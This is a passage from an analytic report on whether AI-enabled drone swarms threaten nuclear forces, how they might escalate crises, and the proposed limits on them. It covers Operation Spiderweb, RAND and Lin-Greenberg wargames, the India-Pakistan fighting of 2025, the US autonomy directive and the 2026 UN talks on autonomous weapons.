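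A Chinese study published in August 2025 claimed that AI could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. An engineer at a Chinese helicopter institute led the research, according to Chen in the South China Morning Post. The figure comes from a computer simulation. RUSI analysts Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal point out that the simulation assumed several layers of linked sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds the submarines make. China might be able to provide these in a strait or in waters it controls, but not across the Pacific.

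A submarine in port is much easier to find than one on patrol, and a small drone might damage it or the equipment that services it. Military Times (2026) reported in July that the US Navy was looking for better ways to defend its missile submarines against drones in port and on the way to and from it. Such attacks could destroy part of a fleet at the start of a war, but they would not reach the submarines already on patrol.

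### Mobile missile launchers

Mobile launchers are trucks or other vehicles that carry nuclear missiles and survive by moving. If a launcher drives away at 40 km/h after a drone spots it, half an hour later it could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, although roads and terrain would rule out much of it. If an attacker's missile takes half an hour to arrive, its target position must be updated in flight, so a drone must keep watching the launcher or find it again just before the missile lands.

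An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to track and destroy every launcher at once. If a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of tracking each one until it is destroyed, two or three will survive on average. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50.

Collaborative behaviour could help more in hunting mobile missile launchers than in most attacks. Drones could divide up the roads, pass the tracking of a launcher to another drone when their batteries ran low, and replace any that air defences shot down. But they would have to do this deep inside the defender's territory, where the defender could jam their messages and mislead them with dummy launchers. If the defender noticed hundreds of drones gathering over its missile bases, it could scatter the launchers further or fire the missiles.

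Satellites can also search for mobile launchers. Johnson expects larger groups of them, with AI sorting their images, to cover wide areas continuously. Unlike drones, satellites do not have to get past air defences or refuel over enemy territory. Mobile launchers could therefore become easier to find even if swarms contribute little, and drones might be more useful for confirming what a satellite had seen.

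A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier if most mobile missile launchers were parked at known bases. Small explosives that could not damage a silo might disable an exposed launcher or its missile. The defender can reduce this danger by keeping some launchers away from their bases at all times.

### Silos, radars and command links

Silos are easy to find because they do not move, but their thick concrete and steel are built to withstand nuclear explosions that are not too close. A small drone carrying between a few hundred grams and a few kilograms of explosive would probably do little more than scar the door. Sending more drones would not help, because a hundred small explosions do not have the effect of one large one. Johnson mentions that a drone might enter a protected site through an air duct, but an attacker could not count on finding an open one at every silo.

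The equipment that connects silos to the government is more exposed. Radars and radio antennas have to send or receive signals, so they cannot simply be buried under concrete. Johnson lists antennas, sensors and air intakes among the targets that suit swarms. If an attack cut every link, missiles could survive in their silos but never receive an order to launch.

Nuclear powers prepare for attacks on their warning and command systems by using several kinds of warning sensor and several ways to send orders. Destroying one radar may leave a country unable to detect an attack from one direction without stopping it from retaliating. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to disable nearly all the communication links quickly and be confident that no hidden one remained. That would be hard to know, because governments have good reason to keep their backup arrangements secret.

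Johnson argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong incentives to strike early at radars and command networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Such attacks could cause inadvertent escalation even if neither side meant to disarm the other.

### Bombers and Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small first-person-view drones from trucks parked inside Russia. Their targets were long-range aircraft at five air bases: Belaya, Dyagilevo, Ivanovo Severny, Olenya and Ukrainka. American University (2025) reports that Ukraine had smuggled the drones into Russia over 18 months.

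The trucks solved the problem of range, which Johnson had identified as the main obstacle to attacking inland bases with small drones. Just over five years before the raid, he had written that such attacks were unlikely within five years.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Soufan Center (2025) gives Ukraine's figures as 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed, including 34 per cent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. Fabian Hoffmann's *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, published by Missile Matters, cites independent analysts at Janes who confirmed that at least 22 were heavily damaged or destroyed. Two American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them, according to AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes*. Russia acknowledged that the attack caused damage but disputed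 how much.

The estimates are partly compatible because a damaged aircraft is not necessarily destroyed. Even by the American figures, 117 drones destroyed about ten large aircraft, or one for every 12 drones. That is a large loss to inflict with small drones, which Ukraine can replace much more easily than Russia can replace bombers.

Operation Spiderweb is strong evidence that drones can destroy parked bombers. It provides little evidence of what cooperation between drones would add, because the drones did not operate as a collaborative swarm. American University describes them as remote-controlled, with operators miles away. Software may have helped some of them steer or aim, but there is no public evidence that they divided the target aircraft among themselves or took over one another's targets. The bases were also much too far apart for small drones at one to coordinate with those at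 another.

Parked bombers are much easier targets than the rest of a nuclear force. They have thin skins, stand close together at a few known bases and can take a long time to get into the air. Hoffmann notes that some of the Russian aircraft were fully fuelled, probably because they were due to fly within a day. Building shelters, using spare airfields and keeping some bombers in the air during a crisis would make such an attack harder.

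### Russia's response

Moscow called the attack terrorism, and some experts warned that it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to Global Voices' *How the impact of 'Operation Spiderweb' is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025). Russia had announced a lower threshold for nuclear use in September 2024, and strikes on several bomber bases looked like the kind of attack that might cross it. Russia has since kept up its conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukraine but has not used a nuclear weapon.

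It is harder to know whether Russia changed its nuclear posture, meaning how it deploys its nuclear weapons and prepares to use them. Satellite images can show new shelters or bombers moving to other bases, but a government can secretly change alert levels or the rules on who may order a launch. The raid may therefore have affected Russian nuclear planning even though no nuclear attack followed.

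Hoffmann thinks Russia probably did not believe its second-strike capability was in danger. Russia has about 700 missiles and bombers assigned to deliver strategic nuclear weapons, and about a tenth of them are bombers. Even if Ukraine had destroyed 20 of these bombers, Russia would have lost around 3 per cent of the total. It relies mainly on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation, and probably never expected its bombers to survive a full nuclear war. The bombers also fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so losing them mattered more to the current war than to deterrence. Hoffmann expects Russia would see the destruction of a missile submarine in dock as far more serious.

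Within days of the raid, Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council argued that analysts exaggerate the risk that conventional attacks on nuclear-related targets will lead to nuclear war. But he accepted that a country might use nuclear weapons if it faced losing a large part of its arsenal.

The raid counts against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads automatically to nuclear escalation, but it is much weaker evidence about a crisis between two nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the raid was the first step in a disarming nuclear strike. If American drones had attacked the same bases, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether missiles would follow. Russia and Ukraine had also been fighting for more than three years, which made it easier to see the raid as part of the existing war.

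### Real and perceived vulnerability

The best evidence of how vulnerable nuclear forces actually are is physical: how far away sensors can detect a submarine, how long a search takes and how many aircraft have been destroyed by drones. What governments say, buy and do is evidence of how vulnerable they think those forces are.

American officials have become more worried since Spiderweb. DroneXL (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unnamed official at US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, called the raid "utterly eye-opening". The command has about 400 land-based missiles, 140 bombers and 14 missile submarines. The concern has a good physical basis for the bombers, because many of them also stand in the open. Massa reports that the US Air Force was already protecting strategic bases with counter-drone systems at the time of the raid, and he recommends adding shelters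 and better sensors. Such defences reduce the danger without encouraging anyone to launch missiles sooner.

Unauthorised drone flights over American bases have added to the alarm. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes a recent surge over military bases and other sensitive sites. In November 2026, five government departments agreed to work together on testing and using counter-drone systems. The only base Vincent names, Fort McNair in Washington, is not a nuclear base, so the surge is not good evidence of a campaign against nuclear forces.

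An unidentified drone over a bomber base would suggest a gap in the base's defences. But without knowing who flew it, nobody could tell whether it was a hobbyist's mistake, spying or preparation for an attack. Guards cannot jam every drone they see, because jamming can interfere with the navigation and communications of passing airliners.

There is some evidence of Chinese fears too. Johnson notes that China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, and that Chinese reports attributed the seizure to a perceived threat to Chinese missile submarines. One drone could not have endangered the fleet, so the incident is better evidence of suspicion than of a real threat. The reports may also have been an attempt to justify the seizure.

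Governments can use such fears deliberately. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raises the possibility that the Chinese claim about submarine survival was a bluff meant to make opponents feel powerless. If American leaders believed it, they might keep their submarines farther from China, even if the system existed only in a simulation.

Networks that protect a country's own submarines can look threatening to its rivals. Defense Magazine's *Beyond the Attack Submarine* describes Britain's Atlantic Bastion, a plan to use networks of underwater drones and other sensors in the North Atlantic to detect submarines and threats to undersea cables and other infrastructure. Crewed ships, submarines and aircraft would join the networks later. Erickson (2026) reports in *Statement for the Record* that China is also building up its underwater drones and seabed sensors, although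 China's main purpose under water is still to attack surface ships. A rival cannot easily tell from the equipment whether a network will track only the submarines that come close or also guide attacks on the rival's nuclear deterrent.

Some analysts suggest using drones against nuclear forces. Massa argues that as China's arsenal grows, drones might help the United States threaten Chinese nuclear weapons while building fewer additional nuclear weapons of its own. He offers this only as a possibility, but a Chinese planner who read it would have some reason to regard American drones as a threat to China's nuclear forces, even if none could yet find a submarine on patrol.

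## Whether swarms could escalate a conflict by accident, and what limits are proposed

There is no public record of two armed swarms starting a fight that neither government had ordered. The evidence on whether they could comes from wargames, accidents with older automated weapons, and crises in which one country shot down another's drones. In one wargame, fast machines led to unintended escalation. In another set of wargames, players responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

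### RAND's wargame on machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame held at RAND to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might change a crisis. Players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea in a future confrontation in East Asia. They responded to one another's moves and could choose how much to let their machines decide.

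The speed of the autonomous weapons led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. Players also changed the settings on their machines to show resolve. This is a risky signal, because a government that hands more decisions to machines has less control over what happens next.

Deterrence has mostly depended on people understanding other people. With autonomous weapons, people also have to predict how machines will respond, and programmers have to decide in advance how a machine should interpret an opponent's behaviour. An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that machines will have to deter one another. If a captain turns his ship sharply to show that he is leaving, another captain may understand, but software could classify the turn as a move into firing position. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially attempts to calm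 a crisis.

The game is evidence that this kind of escalation is plausible, but it can't show how likely it is, because its designers had to decide how quickly the imaginary weapons would react and what mistakes they would make. The study was exploratory, and Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios. Laird, who helped write the RAND report, calls AI's effect on the future battlefield "opaque" in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) and complains that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence.

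Wong and colleagues also suggest studying cases in which automated weapons hit friendly forces or civilians. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. Nobody retaliated because the two countries were allies. Such a mistake can escalate only if the other side shoots back before anyone can explain, which Altmann and Sauer fear could happen between two swarms at close range. Their stock-market and false-alarm analogies concern the same problem, but none of these cases involved armed swarms on both sides.

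### Losing a drone and losing a crew

For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave national security professionals crisis scenarios in which an opponent had shot down an aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some versions and was a drone in others, so comparing the responses showed how much the presence of people on board mattered. He then checked the results with a survey experiment.

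The loss of a drone provoked less escalation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg examined practical and emotional reasons for this. A government can replace a drone, so it may not think the loss is worth a war, and there is no dead pilot to avenge.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike minutes beforehand because it might have killed 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war, so a single case can't settle the matter, but his explanation is what Lin-Greenberg's results would predict.

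The drones in most swarms cost far less than a Global Hawk, so losing a few should be even easier to accept. However, Lin-Greenberg studied the side that loses the aircraft, not the side being attacked. The lack of a pilot gives a government no reason to stay calm when a drone has just hit its ship.

Drones may also cause more confrontations. Lin-Greenberg argues that when drones replace crewed aircraft, states use force more often but crises escalate less. The overall danger depends on the size of each effect. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a decade with crewed aircraft, each with a 4 per cent chance of becoming a war. That makes 0.4 expected wars a decade. If drones triple the number of clashes and cut the chance of war to 1 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.3, but at 2 per cent it rises to 0.6.

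RAND's and Lin-Greenberg's findings can both be right because they studied different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's players had time to decide whether a loss was worth fighting over. In RAND's game, the escalation came from machines acting before people had weighed the consequences.

If one side shoots down a patrol drone near a disputed island, a commander who controls the rest of the patrol can accept the loss and withdraw. But if the other drones return fire automatically, they may hit a crewed ship within seconds and kill sailors. His government would then face an opponent that had lost people, and the low value of the first drone would do little to prevent escalation.

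Wong and colleagues found that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and the other study supports this. If a government is unlikely to fight over a lost drone, its opponent risks less by shooting one down.

### Horowitz on speed and deterrence

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2023 revision of the American directive, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government has more reason to escalate early if it fears losing a war very quickly. It also cannot easily judge an opponent's autonomous weapons, because much of their ability depends on software it cannot see. This uncertainty may add to the pressure to escalate even before any machine reacts too fast.

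Horowitz also saw reasons for restraint. Commanders want predictable weapons, and a weapon that might attack the wrong target endangers its owner. These concerns could delay the use of autonomous swarms, although competition might override them. Fast reactions can sometimes help deterrence, too. An attacker gains less from surprise if the defender can respond before losing its forces, but a false alarm could trigger the same quick response.

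Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in a 2021 CNAS report that if combat became too fast for people to follow, governments could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. Chinese scholars have called the point at which combat becomes this fast a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar". If leaders agreed to a ceasefire starting within an hour, a swarm that had lost contact would keep fighting unless its software contained a time limit.

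### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear powers to use drones against each other on a large scale. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Both countries then sent drones across the border. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops, attack drones that can home in on radars. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places that night. Each country had an interest in emphasising the other's attacks and its own success in countering them.

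These were not collaborative swarms. There is no public evidence that the drones divided up targets or took over from lost members. People also made decisions between rounds of attacks, so the fighting did not test what happens when machines react to one another within seconds.

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan gives some support to Lin-Greenberg's argument that drones can help limit escalation, since both countries could use force and absorb losses without putting more pilots at risk. But the conflict did not stay limited to drones. India said it had used drones to attack Pakistani air-defence radars, and by 10 May, when the two countries agreed to a ceasefire, both were striking military bases. Fighter combat, missile attacks and outside diplomacy all took place within four days, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone whether drones made the crisis more or less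 dangerous.

### What one operator approves

A person who directs dozens of drones could approve very different things:

- **Each attack.** The drones send pictures of possible targets and the operator decides on each one.
- **A list of targets before launch.** Software decides which drone attacks which target, and can change the assignments if some drones are lost.
- **An area and a type of target.** The operator might permit attacks on any warship in a stretch of sea, leaving software to choose the ships.

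Under the American directive, the drones in the first two cases are semi-autonomous weapons and those in the third are autonomous weapons. All three cases could look the same to an outside observer, and a press release could truthfully describe each as "one operator controls 48 drones".

If an operator takes ten seconds to approve each attack, 48 decisions take eight minutes, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 13 km. The operator also needs a usable picture of each target, which jamming may block. Approving a list of targets in advance avoids most of this delay, but the operator may not know that a bus has since parked beside a listed truck.

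If 48 drones dive within one minute, a supervisor who can only call off attacks has an average of 1.25 seconds for each, so in practice he can stop all of them or none. Command by objective, in which software turns a broad order into tasks, makes this kind of supervision likely.

Human approval can also be a weak safeguard. In the 2003 Patriot accident, people were part of the decision to fire but relied on the computer's classification of the jet. In the OFFSET tests, a commander could usually handle the workload of more than 100 vehicles, but the targets were printed markers, so the commander did not have to decide whether a blurred figure was holding a rifle.

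Directive DoDD 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum time for a decision. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon and the situation, so a short target list of warships far from civilian traffic may need less checking than a list of vehicles in a town.

The 2023 version also requires realistic testing and measures to reduce unintended attacks. A weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. For a swarm, this rule may be more useful than a nominal veto. A swarm that can attack only for 20 minutes within a 5 km circle may still attack by mistake, but it is less likely to do so in another country.

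Under the original 2012 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact with its operator was not allowed to choose targets that an operator had not already selected. A review that the White House ordered in 2026 may change such rules.

### A ban and a duty to keep records

Altmann and Sauer favour an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. If both sides obeyed it, two swarms could not start shooting at each other automatically, because a person would have to approve the targets. A ban would also reduce the pressure to copy a rival.

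Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a narrower ban, on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Banning weapons that target people would do little for strategic stability by itself, since the swarms that most worry nuclear powers would attack radars, ships and missile launchers. Banning unpredictable weapons could matter much more, because a swarm's behaviour can emerge from interactions that nobody tested.

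A duty to keep records would help to enforce such rules. In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a way to do this without giving foreign inspectors constant access to military secrets. In simplified form, it would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what he approved and when.
2. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the record. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a different code.
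3. The state gives the code to an international body but keeps the record itself.
4. If another country later alleges an illegal attack, the state hands over the record, and inspectors check that it still produces the same code.

The station has to keep the record because a one-way attack drone destroys itself. A record of 48 approvals in 20 seconds would be good evidence that nobody had examined the targets properly. But a state could refuse to hand over a record or never log the attack. The file could also be false from the start, and the hash would prove only that it had not changed since.

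### Keeping swarms apart and sparing nuclear forces

Rivals could also agree to keep their swarms at a distance. CNAS suggests measures such as areas that autonomous vehicles may not enter, visible markings, and an agreement on how the vehicles should behave when they meet. That agreement would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships and aircraft to avoid dangerous manoeuvres.

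Keeping swarms farther apart would give people more time to decide. Two swarms flying towards each other at 150 km/h each would meet in one minute from 5 km apart and in ten minutes from 50 km. Altmann and Sauer assumed that an operator might need a few minutes to think, so the larger gap could allow a human decision. Distance is also much easier to check by radar than software is by inspection.

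The separation rule would be hardest to apply where it matters most. The Taiwan Strait, for example, is narrow, and Taiwan needs its drones near the coast. Faster drones would need a wider gap. A government planning an attack could ignore the agreement, so separation protects mainly against accidents.

A more limited pledge would ban drone attacks on nuclear missiles, submarines, warning radars and command links. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. That agreement covers places such as reactors and enrichment plants, so it would not protect a missile launcher on the road.

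Many nuclear forces also have conventional uses, which makes them harder to exempt from attack. Ukraine, for example, would hardly have agreed to spare the bombers it hit in Operation Spiderweb. An exemption might therefore work better for missile submarines and early-warning radars than for bombers, though even a radar can be hard to exempt if it also guides conventional air defences.

Another proposal, to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, concerns who can launch them rather than who may attack them. It has also divided the nuclear powers. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

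Armed forces can take some precautions without a treaty. Wong and colleagues recommend that they evaluate the potential of new weapons, and new ways of using them, to escalate a conflict. A navy could, for instance, use an exercise to test how its patrol drones respond to a sudden turn before it sends them near a rival's ships.

### Verification and the case against a ban

Altmann and Sauer accept that a ban would be hard to verify, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. A state would be reluctant to let inspectors read the program, and even if it did, it could install a different one after they left. They therefore put more weight on records of human control than on inspecting the drones.

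Opponents think these problems make a ban dangerous. If two rivals agreed to keep a person in control of every attack but one secretly prepared an autonomous mode, heavy jamming would stop only the honest side's drones from attacking. Fear of this could persuade both sides to prepare to cheat, and the arms race would continue, but less visibly.

Both supporters and sceptics of a drone ban can cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, yet most countries have not built biological weapons. The comparison makes a drone ban look more workable than it would be, because biological weapons are hard to use without endangering one's own side, whereas an autonomous drone could be useful every day of a war.

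Defensive weapons are also difficult to limit. A base facing hundreds of drones may need software to choose targets for its guns and interceptors, since people could not respond to each drone in time. A treaty could exempt weapons that shoot only at missiles and drones. But an interceptor drone given a different target list might attack a crewed helicopter, so inspectors would again have to examine software.

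The United States has argued in earlier UN discussions that autonomous functions could reduce civilian harm, for example by making weapons more accurate. Russia maintains that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of new rules reply that those laws assume a person who can judge whether an attack is lawful, and that it is unclear how they apply when software makes the choice.

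A ban would also not cover many dangerous weapons. Salvos aimed at fixed targets could still saturate air defences, and a semi-autonomous swarm could still destroy parked aircraft on an approved target list. A ban would help stability mainly by slowing exchanges of fire between machines.

### The UN talks in 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules for autonomous weapons.

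GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". This wording could cover a swarm in which one drone finds a target and another attacks it, even if neither can do both. The group agreed on the wording only provisionally. In September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), its members agreed on a text that defines these weapons, which was a step towards possible treaty talks.

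The General Assembly has shown broad support for going further, but its votes cannot force the Convention's members to negotiate. In a 2023 committee vote, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted in favour, while Computer Weekly lists Russia as voting against and China as abstaining. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States switched to voting against, as did Russia, and China abstained again. In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

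The United States also changed its position on military AI in general, opposing a separate resolution in 2025 after supporting a similar one the year before. It objected to a global regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

China has been more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined them very narrowly, as weapons that a person cannot stop once they have started, so a swarm that an operator could shut down would fall outside the definition.

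The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for treaty negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference then worked informally.

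*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports describe the same result.

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
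3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding.
4. By 3.30 a.m., after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to produce a text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters one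 could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

If the next two years produce little, supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention. Rauf compares this with the Oslo Process, which led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after talks under the Convention had stalled. Such a treaty would not need American or Russian consent, and it might discourage other countries from buying autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the cluster munitions ban. If they stayed out again, the treaty would not bind the countries whose swarms are most likely to meet in a crisis between nuclear powers.
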